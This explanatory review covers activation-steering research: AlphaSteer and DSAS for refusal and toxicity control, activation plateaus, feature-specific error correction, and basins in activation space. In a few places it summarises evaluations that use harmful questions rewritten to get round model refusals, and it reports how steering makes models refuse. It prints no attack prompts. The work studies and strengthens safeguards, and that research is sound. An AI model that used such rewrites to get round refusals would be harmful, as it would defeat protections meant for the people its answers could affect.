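The push at one layer is also proportional to λ, but Sheng and colleagues steer at several middle layers, so the pushes can compound. Suppose the matrix from the example acts at three layers in a row and nothing else changes the activation in between. Each layer multiplies the second number of the harmful point by 1 + 1.99λ. After three layers, that number rises from 1 to 3.36 at λ = 0.25, and to 7.94 at λ = 0.5. Doubling the strength nearly triples the total push, even though there is still no threshold.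 In a real model, each steered layer has its own w and r, and other computations change the activation between steered layers, so the compounding may be weaker.

### Results on three models

Sheng and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful questions in seven ways meant to get round refusals. None of these kinds of rewriting appeared in the training data. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was a refusal. Utility is the average of four scores: compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a Python process), quality of answers to general instructions, and accuracy on two maths benchmarks.

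| Model | Refused, unsteered | Refused, AlphaSteer | Refused, plain r | Utility, unsteered | Utility, AlphaSteer | Utility, plain r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 91.9% | 100% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 97.3% | 100% | 77.6% | 75.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% | 62.4% | 2.4% |

(The first two refusal rates for Llama are slightly too low. The seven individual scores average 49.4% and 92.7%.)

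AlphaSteer's refusal rate is a few points lower than the plain vector's, but it keeps almost all of the model's utility. Training Llama to refuse, using the same amount of data, did worse than AlphaSteer, with 68.6% refusals and a utility of 56.9%.

The refusal rates may count some broken text as refusals. GPT-4o had to label every answer as either a refusal or a successful attempt, with no label for nonsense. In one sample, the plain vector made Llama write an encoded string that decodes to gibberish, yet the vector scored 100% on that kind of attempt. AlphaSteer's answer to the same prompt was an ordinary refusal. The rates also depend on the judge. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, put the unsteered Llama at 71% instead of 48%, mainly because it counted harmless-looking answers as safe even when they did not refuse.

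How well AlphaSteer spares harmless prompts depends on the benign data. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's utility fell to 52.9%. But removing all the maths prompts from the full set lowered its score on each maths benchmark by at most four points. Sheng and colleagues explain this by measuring how much of a maths activation lies in the space that the benign prompts mainly occupy. Without the maths prompts, that share fell only from 97% to 92%.

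A larger null space also increases refusals of harmful prompts but reduces utility. When P kept 10% of the directions, Llama refused 81.8% of the harmful prompts. When P kept 99%, Llama refused 98.8%, but utility fell to 42.1% because P included more directions that harmless prompts use.

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AlphaSteer on larger models or on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The lack of tests on reasoning models seems important for any claim about a region of refusal, because a long chain of reasoning gives the model many more opportunities to leave that region.

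### A rival method with a gate

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, criticise AlphaSteer and propose an alternative, DSAS. They train a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish undesired text from neutral text, and use its output to scale whatever steering method they have chosen. For a token with activation t, the gate is

g(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·t + b)))

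where θ and b are learned. The new activation is (1 − g) times the old one plus g times the steered one. Unlike AlphaSteer's score, g cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1, and it changes fastest around the middle. If θ·t + b rises from −2 to 0 to 2, the gate opens from 0.12 to 0.50 to 0.88.

They compared the methods on reducing toxic language. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity the most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%.

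| Method | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

AlphaSteer did worse than DSAS on all three models, and on two of them it also did worse than CAA, which pushes every input equally. But the experiment did not test refusal, and it used 32 sentences per training set, whereas Sheng and colleagues used thousands.

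The poor results may be better explained by a lack of harmless sentences. A few dozen sentences cover only a few dozen of the activation's thousands of dimensions, so most of a new harmless sentence's activation could fall in the supposed null space, and AlphaSteer would push it. Sheng and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they reduced their benign data. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues instead blame overfitting, since the number of entries in Δ grows with the square of the activation's length, reaching almost 17 million for an activation with 4,096 numbers. This overstates the problem, because Δ = rwᵀ, and once r is known, the regression only has to determine the 4,096 numbers in w.

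A gate also complicates any search for attractors. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note that if an early layer has already moved an activation away from the undesired text, the gates at later layers open less. If someone then disturbed the activation back toward the undesired text, those gates would open more and push it away again. The activation would appear to return by itself, although the steering had moved it back. In AlphaSteer, one push can instead make the next one larger, as in the two-dimensional example, where each push raises the score.

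### Is there a region of refusal?

Sheng and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions as λ rose from 0 to 0.4. The benign ones hardly moved, and the harmful ones shifted toward a single direction. Most of this is guaranteed at a steered layer, because every push is a multiple of r. The plots confirm that the scores separate benign from harmful prompts, but activations can move in the same direction without getting closer together. Two activations with the same score receive the same push, so the distance between them doesn't change. If their scores differ, they can move apart. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful point and the halfway point start 0.5 apart and end up 1.58 apart. Only the model's later layers could bring them together, and Sheng and colleagues did not measure distances there.

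The text does converge to some extent. Kwon and colleagues found that earlier steering methods often make models answer very different harmful requests with the same short sentence, such as "I can't answer that". However, they collected these sentences from Llama's usual outputs, so safety training may have made them the most likely way to begin any refusal. Joad and colleagues also found that different refusal directions led to different kinds of refusal, which is evidence against a single destination.

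There is better evidence for a threshold. In an appendix, Sheng and colleagues raised λ in steps on further sets of attempts to get round refusals. Three of these sets showed no refusals at all up to λ = 0.3 and then changed quickly:

| Strength λ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0% | 2% | 49% | 99% |
| Second set | 0% | 0% | 18% | 84% |
| Third set | 0% | 15% | 88% | 100% |

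Refusals in the first set double between λ = 0.45 and 0.5, an increase in λ of only 11%. Such a jump would be expected if the activations were crossing a boundary, but it can also happen without one because the model always wrote its most likely token. The prompts within each set use the same disguise and probably have similar harmfulness scores, which would make the model start refusing them all at about the same strength. The build-up across layers could make the change even steeper.

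A boundary at a fixed distance along r would lead to a more specific prediction. If two prompts start equally far from the boundary and only one layer is steered, the prompt with half the score w·h should need twice the strength to cross it. Sheng and colleagues measured the lengths of the pushes but did not compare them with the strength at which each prompt switched.

If there is a region of refusal, a strong push can also overshoot it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that refusals of unsafe requests peak at a moderate steering strength, then fall to nearly zero at higher strengths. That study steered with SAE features rather than AlphaSteer, and it attributes the drop to general damage to the model. A basin of refusal might still exist, but it would have to end somewhere along the direction of the push.

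Sheng and colleagues did not test whether a steered activation returns after a small disturbance. They also did not test persistence, because they never stopped steering partway through an answer. Kwon and colleagues came closer to testing persistence, with a refusal push that weakens as the answer gets longer. Its strength halves after a quarter of the maximum length and reaches zero only at the end. Meanwhile, a second vector that encourages explanations and safe alternatives grows stronger, so some steering is always applied.

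AlphaSteer may allow a simpler test of persistence if it is applied to the tokens of the answer as well as the prompt, because its push depends on the current activation. Once the model begins to refuse, its activations may resemble those of harmless text, and the score w·h may fall toward zero, removing most or all of the push. Recording the score at each token alongside the answer would show whether this happens and whether the model keeps refusing when it does.

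## Activation plateaus: why small pushes often do nothing

On three sets of harmful prompts, AlphaSteer produced no refusals until its strength passed 0.3. Researchers have measured a similar effect inside models, where small pushes within activation plateaus, or stable regions, have little effect on later layers. Two plateaus meet at a narrow boundary, where a small change has a large effect.

Plateaus could explain why weak steering often does nothing, and they look a lot like basins, although they need not be.

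### Blending two texts

The basic experiment uses two texts that differ only in their last word. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model would most likely continue with "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", which it would continue with "a". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each text. Call these activations A and B. They then made 50 blends

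A + t(B − A)

with t running from 0 to 1, so that a blend with t = 0.2 is 80% A and 20% B. They put each blend in the place of A, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the activation after the last one. If F(X) is that final activation for a blend X, the relative distance is

‖F(A) − F(X)‖ / ‖F(A) − F(B)‖.

It is 0 at one end and 1 at the other. A second version compares the output with both ends:

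r = ‖F(X) − F(A)‖ / (‖F(X) − F(A)‖ + ‖F(X) − F(B)‖).

In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the curve for the two house texts is flat, then steep, then flat again, whereas either curve would be a straight line if the output changed at a constant rate. The output stays close to the one for "very", switches within a short range of t, and then stays close to the one for "in".

Some pairs of texts don't show this. "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust" gave a nearly straight line, and Janiak and colleagues conclude that these two activations probably lie in the same stable region. But the formula divides by the total distance between the outputs, so the line doesn't show whether that distance is small, as it should be inside one region, or large. Untrained models also give nearly straight lines, which Janiak and colleagues take to mean that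 these models have no stable regions. The undivided distances would help to tell these cases apart.

### Early findings and a correction

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported plateaus two months earlier in the 12-layer model GPT-2 small, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's activation in a random direction, keeping its length fixed. The probabilities for the next token barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40°. To turn it that far by adding a steering vector at a right angle to it, the vector would have to be 84% as long as the activation. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

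Heimersheim and Mendel also found that a push toward another real activation changed the output sooner than a push toward an artificial one. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to directions that carry features, but this second claim has held up less well. Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). Moving an activation h toward a target g means adding a multiple of g − h. This also subtracts part of h, which changes the output a lot by itself. When they instead pushed along the difference between two unrelated activations, so that h did not enter the direction, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report that he is less confident in the claim. The correction does not affect the plateaus, which Lee and Heimersheim saw again.

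Janiak and colleagues showed that plateaus develop during training. They blended 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books and recorded the steepest slope of each curve. The median slope increased with model size across models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also increased during training and levelled off earlier in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion.

Steeper curves could mean that the boundaries sharpen, or that more pairs of passages end up in different regions. To check, Janiak and colleagues mapped a flat slice of activation space through three activations of the larger model, OLMo-7B. Early in training, the outputs changed gradually across the slice. Later, the slice split into distinct areas with increasingly sharp borders, so at least some boundaries sharpen.

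They saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma, the family Soo and colleagues used to test FGAA. Explaining FGAA's results by plateaus would therefore be risky without first looking for plateaus in those Gemma models.

### Feedforward blocks do most of the flattening

In later experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, researchers traced where plateaus come from by blending activations early in the model and measuring the relative distance at every later layer. Each layer made the flat parts flatter and the boundary steeper. Blending at a later layer, with fewer layers remaining, produced weaker plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rely on this pattern in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, where they push at layer 2 and measure at the second-to-last layer.

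A process with attractors would behave the same way. Take the rule x → tanh(2x) again and blend between its two attractors, −0.957 and 0.957. The relative distance from the first attractor develops like this:

| Blend t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1 |
| After 3 steps | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |
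| After 6 steps | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

To find out which part of the network was responsible for the plateaus, the researchers froze one kind of block at a time. They first replaced the output of every attention block with its average over all the blends, so that attention could not respond to the blending. This changed the curves little, but doing the same to the feedforward blocks made the plateaus disappear. Finlayson and colleagues also observed that error correction, the tendency of later layers to undo a disturbance, happens mainly in the feedforward blocks.

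Plateaus disappear without the feedforward blocks, which is not too surprising, since these blocks provide much of a transformer's nonlinearity. But attention could have produced plateaus too, because it uses a softmax to weight earlier tokens, and a softmax flattens out when one score is much higher or lower than the rest.

Plateaus do not seem to require LayerNorm, an operation that rescales activations before each block. A version of GPT-2 Large without it gave almost identical curves. However, its developers removed LayerNorm from a finished model and then trained the model further, so other parts of the network may have learned to compensate for its absence.

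Janiak and colleagues also found that the feedforward blocks are most sensitive to their input at the boundary, where more of their neurons switch on or off. Neurons presumably switch elsewhere along the path too, without a jump in the output. This is why the researchers think stable regions are much larger than polytopes, the regions within which no neuron switches. They have not measured the size of a stable region directly.

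### Why a network might correct errors

One theory of plateaus begins with superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. If a network has more features than that, their directions overlap slightly, and reading one feature picks up traces of others, an effect called interference.

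Interference gets worse if a network computes with such features over many layers. If the error in each feature started at 0.01 and every layer tripled it, it would reach 0.81 after four layers, nearly as large as the value of 1 that marks a feature as present. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a feedforward layer can prevent this by taking in features with a little interference and outputting the same features with much less. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one such layer can handle about d^1.5 features in d dimensions, or some 262,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. A network that alternates these error-correcting layers with computing layers can carry out long calculations while keeping the errors small.

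Error correction of this kind would produce plateaus. A push of length 1 along a single feature raises that feature by 1, but the same push spread evenly over 100 features at right angles to each other raises each by only 0.1. A layer that removed every change below 0.3 would keep the first push and cancel the second. A random push in a real model is spread over thousands of features, so it should need to be large to get through.

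The proof covers simple feedforward networks whose features are either on or off, with only a few on at a time. Language models may not work like this, and Hänni and colleagues themselves describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as weak evidence of error correction. Researchers disagree about whether even small trained networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a debate about a network with 50 neurons that has to compute 100 functions. One group says the network mostly exploits a quirk of the task. Others found that it does compute in superposition when trained with a different measure of error.

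### Which directions break a plateau

If the theory is right, error correction should act differently on feature directions than on all others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction and designed a test for it.

They rotate an activation toward a chosen direction by increasing angles, keeping its length fixed, and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest response along whichever direction has the smaller maximum.

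Next, they push along mixtures of the two directions. Let x be the amount of push along the first direction when a mixture breaks the plateau, divided by the amount that would be enough along that direction alone. Let y be the same for the second direction. They find that the breaking points closely follow the curve

x^p + y^p = 1

which is called a superellipse. Its exponent p determines how much harder it is to break the plateau with a mixture. In an equal mixture, x and y are both 2^(−1/p). If the two directions are equally sensitive, the whole push must then be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a push along either one:

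| Exponent p | x and y in an equal mixture | Length of the whole push |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 1.41 |

When p = 2, the curve is a circle, and rotating the two axes doesn't change it, so the model's response can't be used to tell the two chosen directions from their mixtures. When p is infinite, each direction has its own threshold, and the plateau breaks only when the push along one of them is large enough on its own.

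A more general problem with p = 2 is that the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, which can always be rewritten using no more directions than the space has dimensions. Superposition assumes many more features than dimensions, so such a sum can't single them all out. Even with fewer features, a mixture of two very sensitive ones would have more effect than the least sensitive one alone.

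In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured these exponents:

| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference of means for one concept) | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| SAE features | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| PCA | 1.97 | 2.03 |

MELBO searches for the directions with the largest effect on later layers, without being given a concept. PCA finds the directions along which real activations vary most. The 33 contrastive directions include gender, wealth, refusal, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The contrastive result also held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, because the 95% confidence interval for its mean is 2.01 to 2.42.

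Directions from randomly paired texts are an especially useful comparison because they are also averages of differences between real activations, and differ from contrastive directions only in lacking a common concept. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

These effects are small. With p = 2.3, if a single direction breaks the plateau at 40°, an equal mixture of two such directions breaks it at about 42°. The true features might have larger exponents, since difference of means probably finds them only approximately. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8. But a large exponent isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions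 with the highest p also found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

The test also doesn't require a plateau, because any response that rises with the angle reaches half its maximum at some angle, whether or not it starts out flat. This may be why the test works on Gemma-2-9B, even though Janiak and colleagues named Gemma as the exception to their findings.

The results mean that a feature direction used for steering is a way out of the activation's current region, not the region itself. A refusal vector works partly because later layers cancel less of it than of an arbitrary push of the same length. This helps the activation leave the region where the model complies, but it doesn't show that a refusal region lies beyond it. The activation might reach a second plateau, or a place where every further push changes the output again.

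### Building activations from features

If plateaus surrounded every reasonable combination of features, steering with SAE features should usually lead to a plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested whether plateaus surround such combinations. They used an SAE to break real activations of GPT-2 small into features, replaced those features with others, and added the new ones together to make a synthetic activation.

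In the simpler version, they replaced each feature with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original feature's strength. In the more elaborate version, they also tried to preserve the angles between the strongest feature and the rest. They then pushed each activation toward a random one and recorded how far they could push it before the activation after the last layer moved by 20 units.

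Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The simpler synthetic activations had the steepest response, and the more elaborate ones responded about as steeply as random points with realistic statistics. SAE reconstruction errors explained very little of the difference. A plateau therefore seems to depend on which features occur together, and even fairly careful combinations of features can fail to produce one.

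The elaborate synthetic activations did resemble real ones in another test. When Giglemiani and colleagues pushed real activations toward them, the output jumped after about 43 steps on average, compared with 41 for pushes toward real activations and 52 for pushes toward random ones. All these pushes subtract part of the starting activation, the flaw Lee and Heimersheim identified. So pushing toward a synthetic activation can have much the same effect as pushing toward a real one, even if the synthetic activation has no normal plateau around it.

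A steered activation is less artificial than these, because it is a real activation plus one vector. But at the strengths used for FGAA, that vector may be nearly as long as the activation. The model might write about weddings while its activation is not on any plateau, and then only continued steering would keep the activation there.

### From a plateau to an attractor

A model's output can stay almost the same after a push even if the activation does not return to its original value. For example, suppose that the state follows the rule x → x, which has no attractors, and that the output is tanh(5x). Pushing the state from 0.957 to 0.757 changes the output only from 0.9999 to 0.999, but the state stays at 0.757.

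Something similar can happen in a language model. Many experiments measure the effect of a push with KL divergence, which shows how much the next-token probabilities have changed. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence jumps even when they push the activation after the last layer, where no layers remain to correct it. When they measured distances between activations instead, the part before the jump was sloped rather than flat, so some of the push must have survived.

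Relative distances are not conclusive either. If an activation stays 2 units from one end while its distance from the other end grows from 8 to 38, its relative distance r falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The curve gets flatter because the boundary stretches, even though the activation is no closer to the nearer end. Finlayson and colleagues, who read plateaus as attracting basins, also base much of their case on relative stretching.

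Plateaus could also arise because a model has learned its task. Small details of the earlier text alter the activations slightly but rarely change the best next word, so training should make the output insensitive to small changes around real activations, but not necessarily around artificial ones. This would explain why plateaus surround real activations and why untrained models lack them, without invoking superposition. It wouldn't explain how the network achieves this insensitivity, which it might do by returning disturbed activations to where they were.

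Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention learned robustness as an alternative to their own theory. They also suggest that real activations may lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers move stray activations back onto it. In that case, a push away from the surface would fade, but the effect of a steering vector that pushes along it might persist, moving activations to a new place on the surface without crossing any boundary.

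Only a few experiments have directly tested whether activations return to their usual path after being pushed away. *Transformer Dynamics* moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B to arbitrary points and followed them through the remaining layers. It reports that activations moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back fairly close to their usual path. Those moved at layer 31, the second-to-last, did not, which makes sense because almost no layers were left. Activations moved at layer 0 also often ended up far from the path, even though they had the most layers left in which to return. Perhaps early moves are larger relative to the activations, which tend to be small at first, and so may carry them across a boundary.

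Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added steering vectors to the chat version of the same model and compared its activations with those from an undisturbed run. Over the following layers, the cosine between the two returned toward 1, and the component along the steering vector shrank roughly exponentially. The shrinking component is better evidence that later layers undo the push, because growth in the activations can't explain it. The rise in cosine is weak evidence alone, because activations get longer as they pass through the model. For example, if a push of 5 is at a right angle to an activation of length 10, the cosine is 0.89. If the activation grows to 50 and the push stays the same, the cosine rises to 0.995.

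Even so, the model did not fully recover. In another experiment, Hahami and colleagues steered one of ten sentences in a prompt and asked the model which one. When they steered at layer 2, the model named the right sentence in up to 88% of trials, compared with 10% by chance. Every attention head in the next layer responded most strongly to the steered sentence. The push may fade at the tokens where it was added, but by then attention has carried information about it to other tokens. The model's state at any layer includes the activations of all its tokens, so that state has not returned to where it was.

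## Basins in activation space, and steering as movement between them

A steering vector shrinks as it passes through later layers, and Hahami and colleagues think this is partly why steering at layer 20 of Llama has so little effect on the output. But steering often works, so some pushes must survive the later layers. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the layers funnel activations into closely packed basins. In their account, a weak push leaves the activation in its original basin, and later layers cancel the push. A stronger push moves the activation into another basin, where the same layers hold it. If they are right, steering only has to get the activation across the boundary, and it can fail by overshooting the new basin or by falling short of it.

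### Moving an activation around a circle

Blending two activations along a straight line changes their length as well as their direction. Finlayson and colleagues instead turn an activation x along a circle:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a unit vector at a right angle to x. An angle of θ = 0° gives x, and 180° gives −x. If x is (10, 0) and u is (0, 1), a turn of 30° gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10. They tried straight lines first, but far enough along a line the activations become very long, and a layer adds almost the same vector to each of them.

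They pass every point of the circle through a block of one or more layers, f, and get an output curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). Norm growth is ‖η(θ)‖ / ‖γ(θ)‖, the factor by which the layers lengthen the activation. Speed is ‖dη/dθ‖, the distance the output moves per unit of angle. Relative to the rest of the circle, the layers press neighbouring activations together where speed is low and pull them apart where it is high. Finlayson and colleagues call a dip in norm growth or speed a basin, and a peak in speed between two dips a barrier.

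A rule with known attractors shows why a dip in speed is a sensible thing to look for. Apply x → tanh(2x) separately to each number in a pair. The pair has four attractors, at (±0.957, ±0.957), and the two axes are the boundaries between their basins. After one application of the rule to a circle of radius 1, the speeds are:

| Angle θ | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.00 | 1.08 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 2.00 |

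Speed is lowest at 45°, in the direction of an attractor, and highest on the axes.

In several experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all of the earlier text except the marker at its start. Attention then has almost no earlier text to draw on, which isolates the effect of the feedforward blocks, where most of the error correction happens.

### Natural and synthetic activations

One study compared activations from random web documents with three kinds of synthetic activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Random activations have a random direction and a realistic length. Each number in a shuffled activation comes from a different real activation. Gaussian activations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, which makes them the hardest to tell apart from real ones at most layers.

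Norm growth across the layers is moderate near a natural activation and much higher further around the circle. The natural activation often sits on a small peak in the middle of this low-growth region. Random activations lie outside the region. Shuffled and Gaussian activations lie inside it but lack the peak, so a threshold on norm growth can separate them from natural ones.

Natural and synthetic activations differ in how speed varies along a circle drawn through two of them. Two natural activations usually have a barrier between them, while two synthetic ones share a dip. Speed around a single activation doesn't distinguish the two kinds, because both sit in a dip. Finlayson and colleagues measured the barrier's height for 128 pairs and tested how well it identifies natural pairs.

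They report both results as AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen natural case scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Gaussian activations, the figures are:

| Model | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, median layer | Norm growth, worst layer | Barrier between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.897 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
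| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.928 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.830 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

The barrier scores between 0.980 and 0.996 on shuffled activations. Norm growth is less consistent, since it does no better than chance at the last layer of Qwen.

The contrast between natural and Gaussian pairs follows partly from how Gaussian activations are made. Mixing two independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, with weights cos θ and sin θ, gives a point with the same distribution as either draw, so there is no reason to expect a barrier between them. This holds only roughly, because real activations do not average to zero. The barrier between natural activations still means that the layers respond differently to a mixture of two real activations than to the activations themselves, which agrees with the plateau experiments.

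The natural pairs came from random positions in random documents, so they probably differed in topic, grammar and likely next word. The barriers don't show which of these differences matters. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts.

Synthetic activations get shorter at many layers. For an activation of length 10 to shrink when a layer adds a vector of length 3, the cosine between the two must be below −0.15. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.016, so a value below −0.15 is very unlikely by chance.

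As synthetic activations pass through more layers, their norm growth approaches that of natural ones. In an example from Llama, a random activation entered the low-growth region almost at once, and a shuffled one eventually reached a small peak like those of natural activations. This looks like recovery from a very large disturbance, but the synthetic activations may not all end up in the same place, because two activations can grow at the same rate while pointing in quite different directions. The last layers are also poor evidence of recovery. At layer 31 of Llama, norm growth barely distinguishes Gaussian activations from natural ones even when the Gaussian activations have passed through no earlier layers.

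### Steering one token into refusal

Finlayson and colleagues mapped how much the layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct stretch the space around each token of an answer. Each map had the refusal direction as one axis and a random direction as the other. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in a low-stretch region, often with a second, shallower one in the direction of refusal. When it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", its activations lay in the refusal region, with a shallower region in the direction of compliance.

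They then asked about the sky again and pushed only the first token of the answer, more strongly than usual, to the point along the refusal direction where speed was lowest. The model refused. Most maps for the later tokens showed more than one low region, and the activations tended to lie in the one on the refusal side, although they had not pushed those tokens.

Of the steering experiments so far, this one comes closest to testing persistence. However, the model may only have been continuing a refusal that had already begun in its context, in which case its later activations would resemble those of any other refusal.

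The experiment also covers only one harmless and one harmful request. The theory makes further predictions that the experiment didn't test. A push that stops just short of the boundary should leave the model answering the question, and pushes to different points inside the refusal region should all produce a similar refusal. A push of the same size in a random direction would help check whether any strong disturbance to the first token makes this model cautious.

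It is also unclear whether there is a single refusal basin. Each map is a flat slice through the activation of one token. A dip on the refusal side at the fifth token and another at the twentieth could belong to separate regions that lie in the same direction. The barriers between random pairs of natural activations make this more plausible, since they suggest many small basins. In that case, the refusal vector would move each activation to a different nearby basin, and these basins would share a direction from their starting activations.

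### English, Chinese and Greek

Finlayson and colleagues could run a larger test on languages because a single token usually shows which script the model is writing in. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, they computed difference-of-means vectors between Wikipedia documents in English, Chinese and Greek.

Finlayson and colleagues then mapped the stretching across layers 16 to 19, using the English–Chinese and English–Greek directions as axes. Their six example maps, two for each language, all show three low-stretch regions. Every activation lies in the region for its own language. The English region is the largest, and the boundaries form a T, which suggests that one boundary separates English from the other two languages and another separates Chinese from Greek. They see this as a sign of a hierarchy that favors English, the main language of Llama's training text.

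When activations were turned along the English–Chinese direction, the most likely next token was English in one dip and Chinese in the other. This is useful evidence because it connects the dips, which were measured over four middle layers, to the whole model's output.

If the dips really are basins, a single steering strength will suit some activations better than others. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose the strength separately for each activation. Their method finds the dip that contains the activation, then moves the activation to the deepest other dip in the direction of Chinese. If the only other dips are in the opposite direction, the text is probably Chinese already, and the method does nothing. They call the method parameter-free, but it has a maximum strength, and it uses a fixed strength in the fewer than 0.5% of cases where it finds no other dip.

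For comparison, they tuned a fixed strength on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. They also included an "oracle", which tries different strengths on each test case and keeps the one that best avoids non-Chinese output. The tests used 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web text that served as unfamiliar data. Each entry below is the share of cases in which the model's most likely next token was of the given kind. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

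| Method | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned vector | 17.16% | 59.23% | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.18% | 68.07% | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive strength | 10.55% | 69.10% | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 79.13% | 3.92% | 82.36% |

The paper's introduction reports the gain as a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens and a 4% increase in Chinese ones. These are relative changes on FineWeb, where non-Chinese output fell by 1.57 percentage points and Chinese output rose by 3.13. On Wikipedia, the relative changes were only about 6% and 1.5%.

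The differences are statistically significant, but most of the improvement over the untuned vector comes from tuning one fixed strength. The adaptive method closes about 40% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on FineWeb, and about 9% on Wikipedia, where the fixed strength was tuned. So it seems to help mainly when the fixed strength no longer suits the text.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that basins play an active role in the model's computation. Their result supports this, but it may have a simpler explanation. Activations differ in length and in how far they already point toward Chinese, so the same push turns some of them further than others. A method that moved every activation to the same angle from the Chinese direction would correct for this without using basins. If steering activations into a dip still worked better than that method, the case for basins would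 be much stronger.

The method and the theory are also in some tension. If later layers draw everything in a basin to the same place, it shouldn't matter much where in the basin an activation lands. The gain should come almost entirely from activations that the fixed push leaves short of the boundary or carries past the basin. Counting those cases would be a simple check. The test also covered only single next tokens, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep writing in Chinese.

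### Compression, return and saddles

A dip in speed, like the relative distances in the plateau experiments, can come from stretching at the boundary alone. Suppose an activation has length 10, so that before the layers act, the speed is 10 everywhere on the circle, with angles in radians. Suppose the layers change the speed to 15 at the activation and 40 at the barrier. The curve then has a clear dip at the activation, but the layers have made a small push there 50% larger. If the activation has also grown from 10 to 15, the push turns it by about the same angle as before, so the layers have not brought the pushed activation back toward the original.

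A small push, measured as an angle, generally shrinks only if the speed is lower than the length of the output. Finlayson and colleagues measured both quantities, so they could check this with their existing curves.

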